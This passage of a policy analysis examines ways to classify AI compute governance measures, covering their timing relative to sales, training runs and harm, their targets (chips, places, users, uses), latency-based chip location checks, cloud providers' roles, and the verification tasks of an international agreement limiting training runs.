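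None of the ten measures resembles a carbon price, the best-known restriction on demand in climate policy. If sellers passed on a 20% tax on AI chips in full, it would affect buyers about as much as the quota above, and purchases would fall by about 10%. The extra money would go to the government instead of the chipmakers. The tax would still price out the university laboratory before the rich company, and it would not make a government feel any safer without chips.

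Reducing the motive itself would require different measures, and at least three are possible. One is to share the benefits. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international AI project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, that could give all participating countries access to its models. A country with reliable access would have less reason to build its own large cluster. But nobody can stockpile inference, so any interruption would immediately affect a country that depended on the project, and a government that feared an interruption might build its own cluster anyway.

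Another approach is to reassure countries about their rivals. If a country makes large, secretive investments in compute, others may invest more out of fear. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet strength created pressure to expand the American missile programme. Showing what the compute is for could calm such fears. It could also intensify competition, for example if a government learned that it really was behind.

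Efficiency is the least certain of the three. If a model needs half as much compute for each task, its users might need fewer chips. But cheaper tasks also attract more use, and total consumption can rise, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Suppose that efficiency doubles, the price of a task halves, and demand for tasks has a constant elasticity of size ε. Users then want 2^ε times as many tasks, each with half the compute:

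new compute use ÷ old compute use = 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

If ε is 0.5, compute use falls by about 29%. If ε is 1, it stays the same, and if ε is 1.5, it rises by about 41%.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for inference will be elastic (ε above 1). *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a reason from a theoretical model, in which cheaper tokens lead companies to adopt more complex AI agents that use more tokens per task. Demirer and colleagues' estimates are just above 1, which suggests that efficiency gains increase demand for compute only slightly. But these estimates are preliminary and short-run, and companies need time to redesign their products around cheaper AI, so the long-run response is probably larger. Improving efficiency is therefore a poor way to reduce demand for compute.

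Measures that reduce the motive seem to be scarce. None of the ten is mainly meant to do this, and some may strengthen the motive, as when export controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry. Ten chosen measures are weak evidence, but Sastry and colleagues' longer list is similar. Of their twelve mechanisms, the joint project and workload monitoring could most directly make countries want less compute of their own, and both are still proposals.

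The scarcity is a serious gap for a government that wants to slow a race between countries, because restrictions on supply are hard to maintain while every buyer expects to fall behind without chips. It isn't a gap for a government that wants its researchers and companies to use more AI. The scarcity also comes partly from how compute measures are defined. Sharing a model or the income from it doesn't act on hardware, so a list of compute measures would leave it out even if governments had already agreed to it.

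## Before or after which event does a measure act?

A chip quota would act before anyone buys the chips, whereas prosecutors charge a smuggler after the sale. Lawyers call action before an event, usually a harm, *ex ante* and action after it *ex post*. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), lists the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors in designing an AI law. But an AI chip goes through many events before it contributes to any harm, so a measure can come after one event and before the next.

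Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three times at which the law can intervene: before an act, after the act whether or not it does harm, and after harm. A government that refuses an export licence intervenes before the export. Prosecutors who charge a smuggler intervene after the act, even if the chips never do any damage. A court that orders a developer to compensate victims intervenes after harm.

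Shavell adds that these distinctions assume a single act. If someone brandishes a gun and a police officer takes it away, the officer has prevented a shooting but responded to the brandishing. Developing an AI model involves a long series of acts.

### One timeline with four events

Suppose a reseller lies to the exporting government about who will use 10,000 AI chips, then sells them to a cloud company abroad. The dates below are invented. The chips run at the same speed as the resold batch in the earlier example, so together they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

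- March 1, 2027: The reseller sells the chips.
- March 3: The reseller enters the sale in an international chip registry.
- June 1: The cloud company finishes installing the chips.
- June 8: The cloud company checks the identity of a developer that wants to rent them all.
- June 21: The developer notifies a regulator that its planned run will exceed 10^25 operations.
- July 1 to September 28: The developer trains the model.
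- October 20: Prosecutors charge the reseller.
- November 15: The developer releases the model.
- February 10, 2028: Someone uses the model to cause serious damage.

| Measure | Relative to the sale | Relative to the start of the run | Relative to the release | Relative to the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | After | Before | Before | Before |
| Identity check | After | Before | Before | Before |
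| Report to the regulator | After | Before | Before | Before |
| Prosecution | After | After | Before | Before |

All four measures, including the prosecution, are ex post relative to the sale and ex ante relative to the incident. Relative to the start of the training run, the registry entry, the identity check and the report are ex ante, but the prosecution is still ex post. The prosecution becomes ex ante when the event is the release. An author who calls reporting ex ante and prosecution ex post is probably classifying the report relative to the training run and the prosecution relative to the smuggling.

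The due date of the European notice also depends on what the developer knew, because the two weeks can start before the run crosses the threshold. Here the developer knew from its plan that the run would cross it. If it had planned a run just below 10^25 operations and then extended it, the notice might not have been due until about August 12, almost halfway through the run.

One measure can involve actions on several dates, so it is clearer to date each action than to give the whole measure one label. A chip registry would need an identifier on each chip before the sale, a report of the transfer, and later audits. Reports to government can also be useful long after filing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if regulators could trace harmful outputs to a model, they could work with the compute provider to shut the model down and find out who deployed it.

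The events can also come in a different order. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers could steal an unreleased model, and that a model could do harm while only its developer is using it. If someone stole this model in early October, the incident might come before the release, and a safety check planned for November would be too late.

### While the run is under way

Unlike a sale, a training run lasts for weeks, so a measure can act during it. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe two proposals for stopping a run that has already started. A tamper-proof cap would count a chip's operations and stop the chip at a set limit. An offline licence would give each chip a budget of operations, after which its owner would need a new licence. The licence could be delivered on physical media, so it would work even in a data center with no internet connection.

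For a licence to stop a run before it crosses a threshold, the budgets of all the chips together must be smaller than the threshold:

budget per chip < threshold ÷ number of chips

With 10,000 chips and a threshold of 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^21 operations per chip, which the chips in the example reach in about 29 days. A 30-day licence would expire about a day after the run crossed the threshold. With 100,000 chips, the licences would have to last less than three days, so the regulator would have to decide more often as clusters grew.

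Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that licences could be ready within a year if they relied on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. But they rated this version poorly on tamper resistance, and they expected the sturdier hardware caps to need several years of research. Developers might also evade limits on individual chips by splitting a run into smaller jobs.

Halting the chips doesn't delete the weights saved so far, so a developer could continue training elsewhere. Another proposal, model locking, deals with the period between training and release. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer could test the model but would need a key from an oversight body to release it. This wouldn't stop a developer from misusing the model internally.

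The middle class also includes measures that act during deployment, which can last for years. The mechanisms in *Beyond Training* act while people are using a model, so they come after its release but often before harm occurs.

### Shavell's four considerations

The theory behind the choice of timing comes largely from the law of accidents. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) names four considerations in choosing between safety regulation beforehand and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

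A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a model. A party spends *x* on care, has an accident with probability *p(x)*, and then causes harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the total of care and expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

Suppose the party has assets *y* and victims sue successfully with probability *q*. Under liability, it minimises something different:

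x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds the party's assets, the party bears only part of the harm and spends too little on care. A regulator can require a level of care directly, but in the model it doesn't know each party's *h*, so it has to set the same standard for everyone.

Take two developers, one that could cause $4 million of harm and one that could cause $196 million, and let *p(x)* be 1/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of dollars. (These numbers are invented and far too small for real training runs.) If victims always sue, the results are:

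| | Care by low-risk developer | Care by high-risk developer | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1 million | $13 million | $30 million |
| Best uniform standard | $9 million | $9 million | $38 million |
| Liability, each with assets of $36 million | $1 million | $5 million | $40.7 million |
| Liability, each with assets of $121 million | $1 million | $10 million | $30.8 million |

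The uniform standard does slightly better than liability when developers have few assets, and clearly worse when they have more. In Shavell's model, combining a standard with liability is often best, because liability leads the riskier parties to take more precautions than a modest standard requires.

*Knowledge of the risk.* Acting after a harm is more attractive when private parties know more about the risk than the state does, because the harm is evidence of the danger. Developers know far more than regulators about their data, methods and test results, which favours liability. A compute threshold is also a uniform standard of the kind in the table, and it treats two runs of 10^25 operations alike even though their risks can be very different. But the developer's advantage is limited, because neither side can fully predict what a new model will do. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes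 an approval system for frontier AI, argues that AI's possible harms are too hidden for liability to make developers bear the full risk. It cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for the opposing view that liability law should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

*Ability to pay.* Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls it the judgment-proof problem when an injurer cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose a training run would bring a developer $500 million in profit but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the run isn't worth the risk to society. The threat of liability deters the developer only if it has enough to lose:

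$500 million ÷ 0.001 = $500 billion

A guaranteed fine of $1 billion for starting the run would deter a developer with assets of only $500 million. Penalizing the act can deter a much smaller company than penalizing the harm can, but it requires someone to have estimated the risk in advance.

Compulsory insurance can also help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. The developer therefore starts paying before any harm occurs, although victims are still paid afterwards.

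It shouldn't be hard to find out who trained a leading model, since only tens of organisations worked at the frontier in 2024, by Sastry and colleagues' count. But the developer may still escape a lawsuit, because it is harder to prove that the training caused a particular harm. A user may have ignored warnings, or someone may have stolen the model and changed it. Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms tend to be systemic and to raise problems of causality for people who sue.

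The standard remedy is to increase the damages. If victims succeed only a quarter of the time, damages of four times the harm restore the developer's incentive to avoid it, but make it more likely that the developer cannot pay. A registry or a reporting duty could instead raise victims' chance of success by preserving evidence of who had the chips and what they trained.

*Administrative cost.* A regulator has to check every run covered by a rule, while courts are needed only after a harm. If a check costs $1 million and a lawsuit $100 million, checking every run is cheaper only if more than one run in a hundred would otherwise lead to a lawsuit. Few companies can carry out very large training runs, so checking them all should cost little in total. Checking every customer who rents a few chips would cost much more. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a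 dollar for every dollar victims receive.

### Sastry and colleagues' advice and an objection

Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute controls only for risks that justify acting ex ante, meaning before harm occurs. They call compute governance "often a blunt tool" because it usually acts far upstream of the risks, and they note that policymakers have often preferred taxes, fines and penalties after the fact. The exceptions are harms too large for anyone to compensate, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. The case for these exceptions is mainly Shavell's point about ability to pay.

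The advice helps a government decide whether to use compute controls at all. It doesn't help much to classify them, because nearly all of them act before harm occurs.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to strong precautionary measures. They argue that such measures respond to harms that may never happen, burden companies that make useful tools instead of the people who misuse them, and can deprive the public of those tools. They mainly object to restrictions on releasing models, and they consider export controls on chips a modest intervention.

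The objection is weaker against narrow compute measures. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, and they estimate that AI chips for data centers were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. A report on a very large training run would hardly affect a student with a gaming computer. But if a rule stopped the run, everyone who would have used the model harmlessly would have to go without it.

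Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Marchant and Stevens, in a law review article on emerging technologies, classify resilience as ex post, together with liability. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to start building resilience now, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening comes after the release of many AI models but before an attack, so whether it is ex ante or ex post again depends on which event is used.

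### Rules, enforcement and verification in sequence

Al Ramiah and colleagues' three headings are also a sequence in time. Governance comes before companies sell or use compute, enforcement during sale and use, and verification afterwards. One mechanism from each of their three intervention points shows how it works:

| Intervention point and example | Governance: before | Enforcement: during sale and use | Verification: afterwards |
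|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: offline licences | An authority sets budgets of operations | Chips slow down or stop when the budget runs out | The authority reviews requests for new licences |
| Traceability: chip registry | Governments define which chips count and who must report | Governments refuse export licences to sellers with suspicious records | Inspectors compare the registry with factory and customs records |
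| Regulatory: production quotas | Governments allocate quotas | Chipmakers need a licence to produce above a set amount | Inspectors compare production records with actual output |

The sequence makes it harder to propose a rule without considering how to enforce or check it. By comparison, Ansari defines monitoring, verification and enforcement by what they do and gives them no fixed order.

The order is less neat in practice. Reviewing a licence request counts as verification, but it happens during the run and decides whether the run can continue. Enforcement covers two different times, and Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves divide it into proactive and reactive parts. They also say that verification makes reactive enforcement possible, because an audit may uncover a violation that the earlier safeguards missed. The actual order is therefore closer to this:

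rules → proactive enforcement → verification → reactive enforcement → revised rules

On the invented timeline, the identity check in June would be proactive enforcement, an audit of the reseller's records in early October would be verification, and the charges on October 20 would be reactive enforcement. Someone using only the three headings would group the identity check with the charges, although they are more than four months apart and the training run happens between them.

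### Late measures that are scarce

Sorting by timing shows that most proposals concern the period before a violation or harm, and few deal with what happens afterward. Subsidies and public computing don't respond to a violation or harm, so sorting by timing does little to reveal gaps in support for AI.

Few late measures recover diverted chips. In the timeline, prosecutors charge the reseller in October, but the chips remain in the cloud company's data center. A conviction would punish the reseller and perhaps deter others, but it would not bring back the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that customs officers could seize undeclared chips, that suppliers could withhold firmware updates, and that an authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip moved to a prohibited country. Refusing to renew a licence would disable the chip without recovering it. This late measure also depends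 on an earlier one, because the licensing system must already be on the chip. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install an update that adds it.

None of the ten test measures repairs harm or depends on harm having occurred. Shavell's three times come from general legal theory rather than from a list of compute policies, so the empty after-harm category is fairly good evidence of a gap. Still, courts can award damages under ordinary liability law, and it makes no difference to victims whether that law mentions chips. The gap is serious only where ordinary liability fails, for example because the developer cannot pay. Requiring developers of very large models to buy insurance could help, but under the narrower definition adopted earlier, this wouldn't count as a compute measure if the compute threshold only determined who had to buy it.

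Revising outdated thresholds is easy to overlook because it happens on a schedule rather than in response to a sale, a training run or an incident. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technologies at least once a year, since they can become too strict or too loose. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would lower a threshold when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. If the new model needed a third of the compute, a threshold of 10^25 operations might fall to about 3.3 × 10^24. They note that the European Commission can already update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

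A revision to a compute threshold must also specify which event determines whether the old or new threshold applies. Suppose a cut that took effect on August 1, 2027 lowered the threshold from above 5 × 10^24 operations to below it, while a developer was halfway through a training run of that size. The run would be exempt if the threshold on its start date applied, and covered if the threshold on the model's release date applied.

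## Is the measure aimed at the chip, the place, the user or the use?

A measure's target is the fact that decides whether a rule applies, or the fact that a check tries to establish. Sorting by target separates an export licence from a customer identity check, even though both can come before a training run. The licence may depend on where the chips are going, while the check tries to establish who will use them.

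American export controls in 2026 targeted chips, places, users and uses. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. This change targets the chip, because it applies only to chips whose speed and memory bandwidth are below stated limits.

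The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, targets the place, the user and the use. Its licence requirement for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil depends on the place, but also on the user, because it generally exempts chips going to American companies. Its requirement for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies also depends on the use, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

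### Ten checks on exported chips

In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald applied the same idea to checks instead of rules, and grouped the checks by location, user and use. They have no group for the type of chip, which an exporter already knows.

| Target | Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
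| Location | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Location | Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive (setup only) |
| Location | Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Requests to return randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
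| Location | Measuring response delay to trusted servers | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced customer identity checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Use | Audits of compute supplied by cloud providers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

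A high effectiveness rating means a check is hard to evade for state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell companies and brokers who exist to resell chips. A sophisticated actor can get around a medium-rated check, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a low-rated check alone. The ratings are the authors' judgements and don't come from tests.

All ten checks are forms of verification, so a scheme based on function would put them under one heading. Sorting them by target shows that six concern location, including all three rated high. No check on users or use is rated above medium.

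### Location: how a delay bounds a distance

For a delay check, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and updates its firmware so that it can answer a challenge. Someone also has to run "landmark" servers at known locations. When BIS asks for a check, the chip and the nearest landmark exchange messages, the key proves which chip is answering, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

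maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds would not show whether the chip is in China, because it could be 3,000 km away or nearby on a slow network.

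An owner can delay a chip's reply to hide its location, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private high-speed cables could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could work if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. For example, if detours and equipment delays limit ordinary traffic to 100 km per millisecond, the verifier would take a 20-millisecond round trip to mean the chip is within 1,000 km, although a direct cable could have reached Hainan in that time. Assuming the fastest physically possible speed avoids this mistake, but the verifier can then clear fewer of the chips that are where their owners say they are, so it needs more landmarks close to the data centers.

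An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the timing. A state-linked buyer might manage that, so the high rating seems somewhat generous. The check also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Even so, delay checks are cheap for what they provide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, also found delay-based schemes the most promising way to verify location.

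### Users and use: two examples

In an enhanced identity check, the exporter first collects the buyer's legal name, registration number, owners, executives, intended use and data center addresses. It then screens the names against government lists, such as the Entity List of organisations that need special licences, and uses commercial software to look for hidden links to listed organisations. Finally, it certifies to BIS that it found no warning signs or resolved those it found.

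The software can only find links that are in its data, so it may miss those hidden by a complicated corporate structure. The check also identifies the buyer before export, so it doesn't cover later owners or tenants. The other user check is an audit of whether exporters did this work properly, so it adds assurance but no new information about the buyer.

Audits of cloud compute measure how much each customer used. The provider estimates this from allocation logs and billing records, adjusting for the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. It adds up the customer's jobs, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an auditor twice a year. The total would show whether the customer had exceeded a cap, but not what the customer computed.

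The remaining use check compares a customer's stated plans with its company records. For example, a biology laboratory that rents an unusual amount of compute might attract attention. But this is evidence about the user, and a front company with a suitable line of business would pass. Neither use check examines the computation itself.

### Why use is hard to check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers can learn about their customers' jobs. Providers already have billing records and usually data on power draw and network traffic. They can probably use these to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute used. They cannot normally see a customer's code or training data, because they design their services to keep both confidential.

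Classifying jobs from the outside also produces errors. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers ran most such test jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are training runs that a rule covers. If the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 of the 20 covered runs and about 500 other jobs. Fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct, even if nobody tried to disguise a job.

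Purpose is harder still to target, because a company could train very similar language models for customer service and for military planning, and the difference might appear only when people use them. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that some of the worst uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute.

The imbalance in their list has other causes too. They included only checks that somebody could introduce within about a year using existing law, technology or institutions, which excludes much of the work on verifying use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centers within a few years. One way of doing this would need special hardware in the data centers and a separate facility, trusted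 by both sides, to analyse the evidence privately.

There were also few rules about use to check when Avellar and Grunewald finished their paper. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The count also depends on how finely they divided the list. Three of the six location checks are forms of inspection, and merging them would leave four, but the best-rated checks would still all concern location.

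### Countries and companies as stand-ins

When regulators cannot observe a use, they can regulate something that tends to go with it. The stated aim of the November rule is that companies from countries of concern should not train advanced models on American chips. Training is a use, but the rule depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters and how much capacity it gets.

The cut-off of roughly 750 H100s makes sense as a substitute for observing training. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take almost 13 months to reach the European threshold:

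10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

A customer below the cut-off could still train a smaller model or fine-tune an existing one. A Chinese company that wanted 1,000 chips for weather forecasting would exceed the cut-off, although forecasting isn't the stated concern. The exemption for recommender systems excludes one harmless use, but someone then has to verify that the customer is running a recommender system.

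It is easier to establish where a customer is headquartered than what it will use the compute for. The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which should catch some front companies. Targeting the user as a substitute for the use therefore seems reasonable for now, but measures aimed at users, however many there are, shouldn't be counted as covering use.

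### Who carries the measure out

Two measures with the same target can depend on quite different people. A BIS official, an exporter or an outside auditor might all verify a chip's location. Heim and colleagues describe cloud providers as *regulatory intermediaries*, private companies that help to apply public rules, and compare them with airlines. They give providers four roles:

| Role | What an airline does | What a cloud provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
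|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Maintains a security plan | Protects models and data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps passenger records | Keeps records of who used how much compute | High |
| Verifier | Checks identities | Checks identities and what customers report about their jobs | Likely for identity, type of job and amount of compute; not for code or data |
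| Enforcer | Refuses boarding | Slows or cuts off access | High for an account; not possible for a particular model |

Record keeping is passive, while a verifier compares the records with what the customer has reported. An enforcer may also act on outside information, such as a tip from the police. A single role can have several targets, some harder to act on than others. For example, a provider can act on the user by closing their account, but it cannot block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

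Providers are not always independent of the developers they would check. Some AI companies run their own data centers, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them. Such a company would be checking itself, so someone else would have to verify its checks.

For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald consider three main parties. The first is BIS, which already has legal authority to inspect records but has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for the whole bill, which also funds the Justice Department, NASA and others, so the BIS request is about 0.6% of that total. Avellar and Grunewald think even the requested amount would leave BIS short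 of resources, and they favour checks that don't need many more government staff.

BIS's work is also growing, because it can decide on a shipment once but has to oversee rented compute for as long as the rental lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to administer it.

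Exporters have more money and know their customers, but they lose sales when they find a problem. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) explains that, under the January policy, exporters must certify that they are selling China less than half as many of a given chip model as they have sold in the United States. IAPS calls the policy's enforcement weak. Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what resellers do unless they know that a reseller intends to divert chips. This rewards them for not knowing, although BIS guidance forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding information.

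Companies are nevertheless taking on more of the work. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports rising penalties and less government training on how to comply. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, a small share of those in use, and BIS still has to carry out the audits.

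Accredited outside auditors would be more independent than exporters and could reduce BIS's workload. But no accreditation system exists, and Avellar and Grunewald give auditors a possible role in nearly all of their checks. In the check that compares a company's declared use with its line of business, they assign the central step to auditors alone, because company records can be hard to get and easy to falsify when the checker lacks local knowledge.

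Requests to return chips have the clearest target of all, a single chip with a known serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, 60 random requests would very probably expose it:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Yet nobody could run this check today. BIS has no central registry of serial numbers, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise fakes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

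## Can a classification be derived from what a rule must achieve?

Avellar and Grunewald's ten checks all begin with a chip that somebody exported lawfully and recorded. An international agreement to limit training runs would also have to deal with chips that appear in no record. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, therefore start from what such an agreement must achieve. Their premise is that wherever enough compute exists to break the agreement, someone must supervise it. For a rule with a compute threshold, they derive three tasks:

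| Task | Success criterion | Main means | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | No supervised facility breaks the rule | Inspectors on site, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, reruns of declared jobs | Cut the power |
| New chips | All new chips above the threshold enter supervised facilities | Tracking each chip from factory to installation, refusing transfers elsewhere | Halt production |
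| Hidden chips | All existing chips above the threshold come to light and enter supervised facilities | Declarations when a country joins, then satellite images, power records and human sources | None proposed |

The split builds on an earlier proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them.

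### Why three tasks would be enough

If the premise holds and all three tasks succeed, nobody can break the rule. Breaking it requires more compute than the threshold, and every chip used either existed when the agreement began or left a factory later. If both groups of chips are in supervised facilities, any violation would have to happen in one of those facilities, where supervision would prevent it.

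No similar argument works for visibility, allocation and enforcement, or for the stages of the supply chain. Under either classification, a government could have a measure under every heading and still lack the one it needs. But if no measure performs one of the three tasks, that is a gap by definition, because it leaves a way to break the rule. Once one measure fully performs a task, the absence of other measures for that task is not a gap.

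Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that violators will choose the route where they are least likely to be caught. The agreement is then about as strong as its weakest task. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations in supervised facilities and 90% of attempts to divert new chips, but only 40% of hidden clusters. A violator would hide a cluster, and the chance of catching them would be about 40%. Raising the detection rate in supervised facilities to 99% would not change that, unless hiding a cluster cost so much more that violators preferred another route.

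The argument for completeness is flawed because small amounts of compute can add up. If breaking the rule takes 2,000 chips, an owner could hide 1,200 when the agreement begins and divert another 1,200 later. Each lot is below the threshold, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues notice the same problem in their own breakdown and suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each task. With the threshold halved to 1,000 chips, two lots below it could not add up to 2,000.

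Time makes things harder too, since a few chips can do the work of many if they run for longer. Scher and colleagues would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100.) At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 16 chips would take years to reach the banned level:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

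They would take only 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold above which a run needs approval. The limit of 16 therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule. It also means the coalition has to look for very small groups of chips.

### Another breakdown of nearly the same goal

Baker and colleagues start from a similar goal and arrive at four tasks. Organisations first declare what large-scale compute they own and how they use it. A verifier then has to establish that:

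- the declarations of use are accurate
- the declared uses comply with the rules
- known data centers have no large undeclared uses
- nobody has large undeclared clusters

This breakdown is also complete, apart from the problem of small amounts, because if all declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. Three of its four tasks concern compute that the verifier already knows about, compared with one of three in Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten also divide unknown compute into new and existing chips, which Baker and colleagues keep together.

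Deriving tasks from a goal can guarantee that together they cover it, but an author still has to choose where one task ends and the next begins. That choice affects how many policies are counted under each task.

### Counting the policies in eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals under their three tasks. Four of the proposals are plans for an agreement: one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on how to verify an agreement: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report, the paper by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

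Koopmanschap and Barten merge close variants, so visual and infrared satellite surveillance count as one kind of policy. That leaves 15 kinds for supervision, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden chips. Counting the entries in their tables gives these totals:

| Proposal | Supervision (of 15) | New chips (of 11) | Hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
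| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Four plans for an agreement** | **27** | **18** | **9** |
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| **Four studies of verification** | **29** | **16** | **21** |
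| **All eight** | **56** | **34** | **30** |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on supervision and give less attention to new and hidden chips. The raw totals agree, since supervision has 56 of the 120 entries. But a task with more kinds of policy has more places to put an entry. Dividing by the number of places changes the result:

Supervision: 56 ÷ (15 × 8) = 47%

New chips: 34 ÷ (11 × 8) = 39%

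Hidden chips: 30 ÷ (8 × 8) = 47%

By this measure, hidden chips get as much attention as supervision. Neither measure is clearly right. Supervision may have 15 kinds of policy because researchers have had more ideas about it, or because Koopmanschap and Barten divided it more finely, as Avellar and Grunewald did with location checks. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten list permanent inspectors and challenge inspections (visits to check a suspicion) separately.

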